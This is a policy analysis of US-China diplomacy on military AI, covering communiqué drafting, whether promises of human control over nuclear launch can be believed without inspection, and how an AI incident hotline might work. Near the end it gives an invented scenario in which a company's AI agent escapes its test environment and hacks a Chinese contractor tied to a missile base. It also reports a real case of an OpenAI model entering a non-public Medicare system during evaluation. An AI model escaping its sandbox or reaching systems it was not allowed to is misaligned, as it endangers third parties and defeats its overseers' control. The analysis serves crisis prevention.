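Any department that could be blamed for a joint text will want to review it, preferably before the leaders approve it. In 1972 Nixon and Kissinger largely kept the State Department out of the drafting. Negotiators had started four months before the visit, and the first American draft in the Office of the Historian's *American and Chinese Drafts of the Joint Communiqué* leaves the dates of Nixon's trip blank. But when Secretary of State William Rogers and his colleague Marshall Green saw the result, they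 objected that it mentioned the American defence treaties with Japan and South Korea but not the one with Taiwan. Kissinger had to reopen talks with the Chinese diplomat Qiao Guanhua. On 26 February, the day before the signing, they settled the matter by removing every reference to treaties, according to the encyclopedia article *Shanghai Communiqué*.

A joint text on military AI would need review by more parts of the US government, including the Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department's lawyers. The Chinese foreign ministry could hardly make commitments for China's nuclear forces without the Central Military Commission's approval.

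A US president who signs a text with Xi must answer to domestic critics for all of it, including the phrases Xi wanted. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for AI safeguards in September with Trump's resistance to new curbs. ChinaTechNews reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a joint text declared that all AI must remain under human control, Trump's opponents could say he had accepted Xi's position.

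In 1997, China asked for a pledge of no first use of nuclear weapons. In a joint text now, it would probably ask for an opening line about a relationship of strategic stability based on "respect", and the White House would want the term "super intelligence". Each phrase would take time to negotiate, and a government that accepted the other's phrase would probably expect something in return.

### What parallel texts cost

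Parallel texts avoid most of these problems by leaving some disagreements unresolved. In September 2026, for example, the two governments gave the same AI talks different names, so they could later disagree about what the talks cover.

A worse problem is that one side can report an item that the other leaves out. The clearest case is Bessent's account of an agreement on military AI. He said that humans should be "involved" in military decisions. Eight days later, the headline of Udinmwen (2026) described a much stronger promise: *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nobody can correct the headline by citing the agreed wording, because the two governments have not published any.

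Parallel texts can also be slow to negotiate. The single sentence in the Lima readouts took about a year because the two governments agreed on its wording before publishing it separately. They did much of the work that a joint text would have required.

### An illustration: drafting one sentence on human control

The following exercise is invented. Neither government has proposed this sentence, and the reactions are inferred from their public positions. Suppose that an American official suggests:

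*The two sides affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons or to launch a major military operation, and the AI systems that inform it.*

| Words | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| "The two sides affirm" | Accept | Accept |
| "humans must control" | Accept for nuclear weapons; prefer "be involved in" for the rest | Accept |
| "any decision to use nuclear weapons" | Accept | Accept, but ask to add no first use |
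| "or to launch a major military operation" | Ask for a definition of "major" | Strike |
| "and the AI systems that inform it" | Change "AI" to "SI" and "control" to "oversee" | Strike |

"Affirm" suits both governments because it expresses a belief. "Undertake" would sound like a legal obligation, and treaty lawyers would get involved. "Control" is Xi's own word, and Bessent has spoken of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", so neither government could easily object to it in principle. But American officers would want to protect automatic defences and some cyber operations, so they would prefer "involved" outside the nuclear field.

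Beijing would have a political reason to delete the phrase "major military operation". The largest operation its forces plan for is against Taiwan, which it regards as an internal matter. Agreeing with Washington on how China may start such an operation would imply that Washington had a say in it. Beijing might offer Xi's general statement about AI instead.

The final phrase would do the most to reduce the risk of a war started by a false alarm, but it is also the phrase the two governments are least likely to agree to. The United States made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it could probably accept a softer version. China would probably refuse even that, to avoid questions about how its warning system works.

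If each side then withdrew what the other could not accept, including no first use, this would be left:

*The two sides affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.*

This is almost the Lima sentence. "Any decision" is slightly wider than "the decision", because it more clearly includes a choice made in advance or by a field commander. If the wider wording caused trouble, the drafters could go back to the Lima wording, which both governments have already cleared in both languages. They could also replace the ambiguous Chinese version with 使用核武器的决定应始终由人类控制 ("the decision to use nuclear weapons should always be under human control"), which can be read in only one way.

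The format of 1972 would let them save some of the deleted material. After the common sentence, the text could continue:

*The U.S. side stated that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The Chinese side stated that AI should always remain under human control and that nuclear-weapon states should undertake not to use nuclear weapons first.*

Officials have already expressed all of these views in public. The American passage would finally put Bessent's account in writing, though only as a US position. Trump might dislike seeing no first use in a document he had approved, but it would not bind him any more than China's support for revolution bound Nixon.

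### When to use which form

A joint text is feasible when the two governments can reuse words they have already accepted and when those words don't require either side to reveal or give up anything. A sentence on human control of nuclear decisions meets both conditions. Trump and Xi could issue one in Miami in December, especially since they approved a joint declaration on nuclear war in November. The main benefit would be Trump's written endorsement of what Biden endorsed at Lima. A text as detailed as the Sunnylands statement would need negotiators who meet regularly and gradually agree on more language, which the AI Dialogue has barely begun to do.

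Matching texts are the better choice for new commitments with contested vocabulary, such as the rules of the incident channel. Waiting for a single document could delay the channel for months while officials argued about "super intelligence" and "respect". The 2015 agreement is a reasonable model, in which the governments agreed on the central promise and each wrote the rest in its own words. For the incident channel, they would need to agree word for word, in both languages, on at least the definition of an incident, which would determine when one government had to call the other.

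## Can a promise of human control be believed without inspection?

Even without inspection, each government can reasonably believe that the other will not let a machine launch nuclear weapons, mainly because neither has much reason to want that. The promise itself adds little to that confidence. It would be more credible if a government that lied were more likely to be caught or had more to lose if caught, and most of the serious proposals for strengthening the promise would work in one of those two ways.

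### The sceptic's argument

In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asks whether promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions might be "temporary and tactical", since the use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify. A full version of the sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. A government can change the software in its nuclear command system without outsiders noticing.
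2. Neither government will let the other inspect that system.
3. A government that hands decisions to machines gains by denying it.
4. So a government would promise human control whether or not it meant it, and the promise tells the listener nothing.

The claim about software is mostly right. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a software update. An update could remove the need for an officer's approval while the computers, bunker and crew stayed the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists five principles for using AI in nuclear forces, one of which is to recognise how hard AI restrictions are to verify.

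Big changes may be harder to hide. According to Perry World House, armed forces benefit from a technology only after they build it into training, doctrine and routines, and they do this slowly. A force that no longer expected officers to approve a launch would probably retrain them and rewrite its manuals, and a foreign intelligence agency might notice. But smaller changes could escape notice. If an update made a warning system's advice harder to override, for example, the crew might go on working exactly as before.

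A promise of human control over nuclear weapons would be hard to verify by inspection. American nuclear command consists of about 204 systems and subsystems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile but gave them no access to command software. Perry World House cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much. Command software is an extreme case because an inspector who read enough code to confirm that a launch needs human approval would also learn a lot about how to block or fake that approval.

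The weakest of the four claims is that a government that has delegated control gains by denying it. An automatic retaliation system deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would have a reason to advertise it. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so governments don't always do this. There may also be few governments that have delegated control. AI Frontiers points out that an enemy could manipulate the data fed to an AI system, and that nobody has data from nuclear wars to train one on.

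Warning and advice are more tempting to automate because speed matters in both. A government could automate them and still truthfully say it was keeping the Lima pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement **cheap talk** when it costs the speaker nothing to make, whether or not it is true. A used-car dealer's claim that "this car is reliable" is an example. A **costly signal** costs a liar more to send than it costs an honest speaker. A five-year warranty is one, because it costs the dealer little if the car is sound and a lot if it isn't.

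A promise of human control is cheap talk if nobody can ever find out that it was false. The risk of exposure can turn it into something more like a warranty. The following numbers are invented to show how. Say that a government that has delegated nuclear decisions to machines gains 2 units by promising human control, because its rival relaxes and other countries stop complaining. It keeps that gain even if someone later exposes the lie, but exposure costs it 10 units in lost trust and in the rival's countermeasures. If the chance of exposure is q, the average result of lying is:

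2 − 10q

The government therefore gains from lying unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. Suppose the rival initially sees a 10% chance that the government has delegated.

| Chance of exposure | Average result of lying | Who makes the promise | Rival's estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | Honest and delegating governments | Still 10% |
| 30% | −1 | Honest governments only | 0% |

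The sceptic is right in the top row, where the rival learns nothing from the promise, but in the bottom row the rival can fully believe it. Real cases would usually fall between the two, because governments differ in how much they fear exposure. If that fear kept half of the delegating governments from promising, the rival's estimate would fall from 10% to about 5%.

Vague wording makes lying more attractive. A government caught lying can argue that it kept to the text, so its loss from exposure might be 4 units instead of 10. Lying would then be worthwhile unless the chance of exposure was above 50%.

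But the chance of exposure grows over time. At 4% a year, it reaches about 22% after six years, which is just enough to deter the lie. This assumes that the leaders care as much about exposure in six years as they do today, which is unlikely for a president who will leave office before then.

Even if Washington and Beijing accepted inspections on the scale that Washington and Moscow accepted for missiles under New START, a government might still think it could get away with a lie. That treaty allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. If inspectors could examine 18 of the 204 American systems each year, chosen at random, and one system contained forbidden software, they would have about a 9% chance of picking it in the first year. They would have to examine 41 systems to raise the chance above 20%, and they would also have to recognise the software when they saw it.

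### Why the promise may still be worth something

The usual answer to sceptics is that both governments want human control for their own reasons. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. A party that insists on commanding its army would be unlikely to give up command of its missiles. If neither government wants to hand that control to AI, neither has a reason to lie about it. The promise then works like an agreement to drive on the right, which drivers trust without inspectors because nobody gains by driving into oncoming traffic.

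This answer works well for launch decisions but badly where a government that has delegated decisions to AI would still benefit from a slower rival. A military whose AI can pick targets in minutes would benefit if its rival spent an hour on human review, and would readily promise to do the same. The same problem arises in cyber operations and in any use of AI to locate missiles.

Public promises can also influence a government's own officials. In May 2026 the Trump administration told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The promise goes further than the Lima statement because it covers the information a president receives. It also shows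 that the administration has kept the main commitment of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. An American officer who opposes a proposal to automate part of the warning process can now cite a Trump administration document.

Chinese officials can cite similar language. The arms control white paper of November 2025 says that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, repeated the point about weapons in March 2026. But he was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he may have been criticising the US government more than instructing Chinese officers. In either country, public statements are most useful when the leader means them and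 subordinates are tempted to take shortcuts. They would do little to stop a leader who secretly ordered an exception.

A promise also gives the other side a standard to cite when it complains, as the 2015 hacking promise did for the US trade representative. Hacking victims can often point to logs and missing files, but a secret change to launch software has no victim until something goes wrong, when a diplomatic protest would be too late to help. The standard is more useful when evidence surfaces earlier, such as a contract or training manual that contradicts the promise. The US government publishes far more of this material than the Chinese government does, so China would find it easier to hold the United States to its promise.

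### Law and doctrine

A government can make its promise more believable by turning it into rules that are awkward to break. Congress partly did this in section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, which endorses "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Unlike the administration's NPT report, the section doesn't cover the information behind those decisions. John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, recommends more international cooperation and writing human oversight of nuclear decisions into federal law. A clear statute would make a broken promise more likely to be exposed, since members of Congress could question commanders about it under oath. A Chinese law would add less credibility because China's legislature does not challenge the party leadership.

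The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command urges nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control. The word "operationalizing" is useful because it means the policies should include procedures as well as principles.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them. Among other things, he wants nuclear states to keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and to stop using AI to select nuclear targets. He calls such barriers "firebreaks". Unlike a software rule, a physical gap cannot be undone by an update. Outsiders still could not see the gap, so it would protect against accidents better than it would reassure a rival. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the association proposes technical talks between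 the nuclear powers on how to build firebreaks.

Experts disagree about whether a country should limit itself before its rival does. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends self-imposed limits, while *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, argues that military AI needs commitments that other countries can verify. The case for acting alone seems stronger for nuclear launches. A country that refuses to let an unreliable machine start a nuclear war is safer even if its rival is more reckless. With AI that picks conventional targets, a country that holds back could lose a battle, so it has much more reason to ask for proof that the other side is doing the same.

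RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) combines the two approaches. It proposes requiring a formal "AI Finding" for any AI system that the United States integrates into lethal targeting, to ensure that a civilian has authorised it. Washington could then ask China's Central Military Commission for the same transparency. It makes diplomatic sense for Washington to go first, but nothing obliges Beijing to do the same.

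### Agreeing what "human control" means

The Pentagon has defined some of the relevant terms since 2012. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the machine doesn't need approval to go ahead. A government could describe both arrangements as human control, but they could have very different results in a crisis. If the officer is asleep, confused or dead, a weapon with a human on the loop still fires, while one that needs a human in the loop doesn't.

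*AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that workshop participants found no agreed understanding of what promises of human control mean in practice. Unofficial experts have begun defining the vocabulary. For Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American and Chinese sides of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue wrote separate lists of definitions so that each could see what the other meant. They added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

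The United States and China have parallel lists of terms, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they had not finished an agreed glossary, and that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese experts had begun to spell out. Russia could add to the difficulty because it is a party to the dialogue on nuclear risk that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen, and it opposes using the phrase in international agreements on the grounds that international law does not define it. The United States and China would avoid this obstacle if they agreed on a definition between themselves.

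### Two essays from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

About two weeks before Xi's state visit in September 2026, two participants in the dialogue published a pair of essays titled *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings gave an American perspective and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University a Chinese one. A Reuters report describes their proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her reason is that the country under attack might not be able to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one.

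Jiang proposes a longer list of measures. He would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" as well. Without one, the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

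On nuclear command systems the two authors are close. Both would stop a machine from starting an attack, and neither proposal would stop a human from ordering one. They differ more on what else the rules should do:

| | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Who may start an AI-enabled cyberattack | Limits on AI in nuclear and cyber operations, and what to do if they fail |
| Nuclear launch | Outside her cyberattack rule | AI must not decide |
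| Infrastructure | "Strategically important" | Names energy, finance and healthcare |
| Meaning of human control | Humans alone may start the attack | The two countries should agree on a definition |

Sisson's rule is easier to state and probably easier to agree on, but it would let a person approve an operation in a minute and then leave the AI to choose its own route through a network for a week. Jiang's definition could prevent this if it covered what the person must know and whether they can stop the operation later, but it would take much longer to negotiate, given how little progress there has been on the glossaries.

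Neither proposal solves the problem of verification. Investigators who find an intruder in a network can study its code, but they may not be able to tell from it whether a person approved the attack. Sisson's rule would still make it harder for a government to excuse an attack. If the government had promised that only humans start such attacks, it could not blame a machine without admitting that it had broken the promise or lost control of its software.

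Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In China, the obvious office to consider them is the foreign ministry's arms control department, which officially handles AI. In Washington, they would have to go through the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, none of which is clearly responsible for the subject.

### Expert briefings and tests of human review

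Several American proposals would move the work from the leaders to officials or technical experts. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the promise of human control. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wanted Trump to reaffirm the promise in Beijing and move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Kimball proposed that nuclear states report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI in their command systems and how they reduce the risks. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were holding no talks as of July 2026 on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

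A detailed lie in a briefing is harder to maintain than a short one. Suppose Chinese officers say that two people must separately review every alarm, and describe how the army trains them. American intelligence can compare this with what it already knows about Chinese units, and one intercepted message could contradict it. Analysts can check much less in a sentence about "human control". It is hard to choose details that are informative but do not help an attacker. The number of reviewers and the length of their training are probably safe to disclose, but the location of their communication links is not.

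The two militaries could also use exercises to measure how often their reviewers reject the machine's mistakes. The earlier false-alarm example depended heavily on this rate. If a military secretly planted 20 false alarms over a year, a reviewer who catches 95% of them would reject about 19. A reviewer who catches only half would reject 18 or more in about one in 5,000 such tests. Even a small test could therefore distinguish a careful reviewer from one who mostly trusts the machine, provided that the reviewers did not guess they were in a drill. Real false alarms may also be harder to recognise than planted ones.

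The results would be more useful to the military that ran the test than to its rival, which could not tell whether they were genuine. But participants in the FAS workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into nuclear command, so each government has a reason to develop such tests for itself. The two governments could then compare methods without exchanging scores. They could also invite each other's experts to watch a test on a mock warning system, which would show how reviewers work without revealing real sensors.

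### What Beijing and Washington might accept

Perry World House's November 2026 paper begins with the failure of older methods. New START expired in February without a successor, and the NPT review conference in the spring ended without an agreed outcome. The paper expresses doubt that treaties designed for two superpowers can work for three. It proposes linking nuclear risk reduction to the existing interest in managing AI, and introduces a project to find near- and longer-term measures that Beijing and different kinds of American leader might accept.

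The paper considers three common objections to agreements on new technology: it changes too fast, governments want to keep their options open early on, and private companies build much of it. It accepts that these obstacles are real but argues that people often overstate them. On speed, it replies that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that will remain in flux "for years rather than months". On private companies, it points out that commercial AI already has partly public standards and testing practices, which an agreement could cite more easily than anything from a classified programme.

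Both replies have limits. Slow absorption describes doctrine and training well, but a military that rents a commercial model may get a new version every few months, and each version may behave differently. A rival can learn from a public testing standard how to run a test, but not whether the other side's secret system passed it. The paper lists commitment problems among the remaining challenges.

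Chinese experts may be open to modest measures. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two sides to identify red lines both can accept. Jiang argues in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining meaningful human control will take more research on how armed forces use AI.

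China could start by saying publicly whether its promise covers the information that leaders receive, as the American report to the NPT conference does. It could answer in one sentence without describing any sensors. If it said yes, American officials would have a more exact promise to check against other evidence. If it declined to answer, they could not conclude that China had automated its warning system, because Beijing keeps so much else about its nuclear forces secret.

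## What would the AI incident channel need in order to work?

The AI incident channel would need people at both ends who are allowed to answer at once and who agree on what is worth a message. AI companies would also have to tell their own governments quickly when a model does something dangerous. Neither government has said publicly that it has arranged any of this. The two countries' other crisis lines have often failed because nobody in Beijing picked up.

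### What is public so far

Bessent proposed the channel in New York on 20 September 2026, and both governments announced it at the end of Xi's visit. China has said very little about it. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Guo told the reporter to ask the department responsible, 第一财经 reports. Four days later, another foreign journalist suggested that the arrangement followed American thinking, because Washington preferred narrow warnings and Beijing had always wanted broad rules. Guo did not describe the channel, but replied that the United Nations should be the main forum and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

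Bessent has said more, though not consistently. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. He may have meant the detailed procedure. On 10 November he said the two countries were establishing a direct way to warn each other, which suggests the channel was not yet running.

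In the interview Brown was reporting, on "The Axios Show", he gave as his reasons uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He did not mention nuclear command. He was particularly worried about Chinese open models, which anyone can download and which he considers 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but "without guardrails". He thought Beijing had started to share this worry after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

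By mid-November the two governments still had not defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The published texts set no deadline for a reply.

### Why earlier calls went unanswered

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried text, not speech. They used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate, so Soviet commanders did not have to guess why they were there. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose, letting one government explain an incident before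 the other has to guess at its cause.

The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and added a defence telephone link in 2008. The links have a poor record in crises. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, American calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused and later said that Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" for talks.

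Carla Freeman describes a wait for a decision from the top, which explains part of this record. According to AsiaOne, she adds that junior officers have no power to take the initiative. But the remark about atmosphere suggests that Beijing also refuses calls as a protest. Better procedures could shorten bureaucratic delays, but they would do little about a deliberate refusal by the leadership.

Some calls do get through. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists a crisis in October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that no attack was coming. Unlike Austin, Milley was calling to offer reassurance, and the United States had not just shot something down. A call to admit one's own AI accident would resemble Milley's, but a call to ask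 about a network intrusion would be more like Austin's, and Beijing might treat it the same way.

Several experts think the channel would need regular meetings before anything goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the two countries need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' maritime safety talks, which began in 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. That seems right but incomplete, because China cancelled the maritime talks too after Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until 2024.

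### What should trigger a message?

Bessent first spoke of incidents that could affect national security. By November the channel was to cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A rule based on whose model is involved is simple, but it fits some dangerous cases badly. Each government could instead report any incident that the other could mistake for a deliberate attack.

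| Incident | Serious incident with a country's own model? | Could look like an attack by the other state? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model sends Chinese data to an American company | Yes, so China would report it | Probably not |
| Criminals in a third country use a Chinese open model against American hospitals | Unclear, and China may not know | Yes |
| An American agent under test enters a Chinese command network | Yes | Yes |
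| Ordinary malware with no AI spreads into a command network | No | Yes |

Under the ownership rule, Beijing would be expected to report incidents like the Kimi leak, which are embarrassing for it but not urgent for Washington. The rule would probably miss the hospital attack, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model after they download it. The incident in the last row would be hard to handle through any channel limited to AI, because the victim may not be able to tell what kind of software got in.

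A rule based on how an incident looks has a good precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create the same risk. Neither side had to establish who was responsible before reporting.

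Such a rule leaves room for judgement, and the two governments worry about different things. Brown notes that China's spy chief has warned of AI being used for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Beijing might therefore want to report a flood of AI-written political messages, which Washington would probably call free speech. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack. The negotiators could start with intrusions into government networks and critical infrastructure, where they are most likely to agree, and leave political content out.

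### Should civilians or soldiers answer?

An AI incident can be both civilian and military, for example when a company's AI agent breaks into a military network. Lawfare argues for a hotline that covers civilian frontier models (the most advanced ones) as well as weapons. In September, Tianjiao Jiang proposed a dedicated military line. The economic officials who negotiated the channel are not an obvious choice to run either line, because they don't monitor networks overnight.

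In 2013 the United States and Russia dealt with the same problem in cyber security by setting up several links. Their computer emergency teams could exchange technical data, their nuclear risk reduction centres could pass formal messages around the clock, and two senior officials could telephone each other. The United States used the formal link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. A similar arrangement would suit AI. A civilian technical desk could take the first message and pass it straight to the military if it concerned a military network.

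The military half depends partly on the memorandum that the two armed forces pledged in September to sign. Wu reports that it is meant to strengthen crisis communication and prevent crises. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told her that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The announcement gave no signing date, and Bessent did not mention the memorandum in the reported parts of his interview after Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the militaries have signed it.

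Signing a memorandum would not be enough. In 2015 the two militaries agreed on rules for using the defence telephone link in a crisis, but Beijing still refused Austin's call in 2023. Calls on the link also require 48 hours' notice, and existing channels lack people who can judge how serious an AI incident is, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. A useful memorandum would mention cyber and AI incidents by name and remove the notice period for them.

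Leaders could also help with the problem Freeman describes by approving a few replies in advance, such as "received" and "we are investigating and will write again by 06:00". A duty officer could then send them without asking anyone. The governments could require an acknowledgement within 15 minutes and an update within two hours. An acknowledgement concedes nothing, so even a cautious leadership might allow it.

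### What should a message contain?

The recipient has to know that a message is genuine. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, so encrypted text is safer than a telephone call, and it also gives translators exact wording. The two governments could exchange encryption keys in person and send test messages every day. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour. The equipment should not depend on networks that an intruder might already have entered. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project called CATALINK to build a more resilient communications system for preventing conflict.

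According to AsiaOne, a government could use a hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third option is probably the most useful in the first few hours, when often nobody knows what happened. A government that feels obliged to explain everything at once may guess wrong, and correcting itself later makes it look as if it lied.

Most of what the other side needs in those hours is not very secret. A first message could include:

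- when the activity started and whether it is still going on
- the internet addresses it came from
- whether the sender's government ordered it, if known
- what the sender is doing to stop it
- when the next message will come

The sender can leave out how the model got in and what else it can do. A victim can report the hostile addresses without revealing which sensor detected them or what the network is for. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise thinks the two governments could begin by sharing a little non-sensitive technical data, though he warned that distrust could hinder progress.

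### Could a message be a trick?

A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident and gain time, so the recipient has to consider the sender's actions as well as its message. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a military network, asks Washington about it, and thinks there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that the attack is deliberate.

| What happens within an hour | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was deliberate | Beijing's new estimate that it was deliberate |
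|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 10% | 50% | 56% |
| "It was an accident", but the intrusion continues | 10% | 45% | 53% |
| "It was an accident", and the intrusion stops | 80% | 5% | 2% |

The message helps only when the intrusion stops. A real attacker would usually have to give up the attack to produce the same evidence, but one that had already planted what it needed could stop without losing anything. If every deliberate attacker who replied also stopped, Beijing's estimate after the third outcome would be about 14%, and its engineers would still have to search the network.

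The first row shows why announcing a channel and then not staffing it could be worse than having no channel. Washington's silence means little if Beijing has no line to call, but it looks suspicious once both governments have promised to answer. In this example, silence then almost triples the estimate.

Fear of blame may discourage honest messages too. After the Hainan collision in 2001, China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days and demanded an apology. In the letter that ended the standoff, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for its plane's landing without permission. China presented this as an apology, but Washington denied it was one. A US official who remembers that episode might hesitate to tell Beijing that an American model is out of control.

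The two governments could agree that sending a message is not an admission of legal responsibility and that the recipient will not publish it for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Neither could promise complete protection, because a company that lost data might sue, and Beijing might still leak a message that embarrassed Washington. But a government that leaked messages would probably get fewer warnings afterwards.

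### An intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday afternoon in December. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into a Chinese telecom contractor. The company does not know that the contractor also maintains a backup link for a Rocket Force missile base. It is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

By 03:00 the contractor's engineers have noticed an intruder using rented servers in the United States to copy passwords faster than any person could. They cut the backup link as a precaution and telephone the base. The base now has one fewer way to receive orders, and its commander has reason to wonder whether the intrusion was meant to cause that.

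At 04:00 nobody in Washington knows about the intrusion. If governments could use the channel only to report their own accidents, Washington would have nothing to send, so the channel must also carry questions. Beijing sends the time of the intrusion and the American addresses and asks Washington to stop it, without mentioning the base.

An American duty officer acknowledges the message at 04:10 and promises an update by 06:00. The officer finds out which cloud company owns the servers, and the company shuts them down at 04:50, before anyone understands what happened. Chinese engineers can see that the traffic has stopped.

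At 06:00 Washington writes that it did not order the intrusion, that the intrusion seems to have come from a company's test, and that the company is keeping its records. Beijing cannot check most of this yet. The base stays on higher alert but keeps its mobile launchers in their garrison. During the day the Americans send a list of the accounts the agent used, which helps the engineers look for anything it left behind. By Sunday morning the backup link is working again.

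Without a working channel, the same night could go differently. The engineers' report moves up the Chinese chain of command, where nobody is authorised to contact Washington. At 07:00 the leadership still does not know who is responsible and sends some of the launchers out of their garrison. American satellites detect the movement an hour later. Washington has no explanation for it and raises the alert level of its forces, which to Beijing seems to confirm that an attack is coming. At 10:00 the company finds the agent's activity in its logs and calls its lawyers. The American government eventually offers the true explanation, but by then it sounds to Beijing like a cover story.

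For the channel to work, someone in Beijing must be willing to send a message at 04:00. It would help if both governments had already accepted the proposals by Melanie Sisson and Jiang that no machine may start an attack on nuclear command systems. If Beijing detected an intrusion into its systems, it could then ask whether a human had ordered it, and a truthful "no" would commit Washington to stopping it.

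### Governments can only report what they know

A 2026 case shows how slowly news of an AI incident can reach a government. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

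The delay was between nine and about 17 weeks, depending on the exact dates, and may include time before OpenAI noticed the breach as well as the time it took to tell anyone. In the invented scenario, Washington had about two hours. Australia is also a close American ally. A company would probably find it harder to report an intrusion into a Chinese military network, because it might fear a criminal investigation as well as bad publicity.

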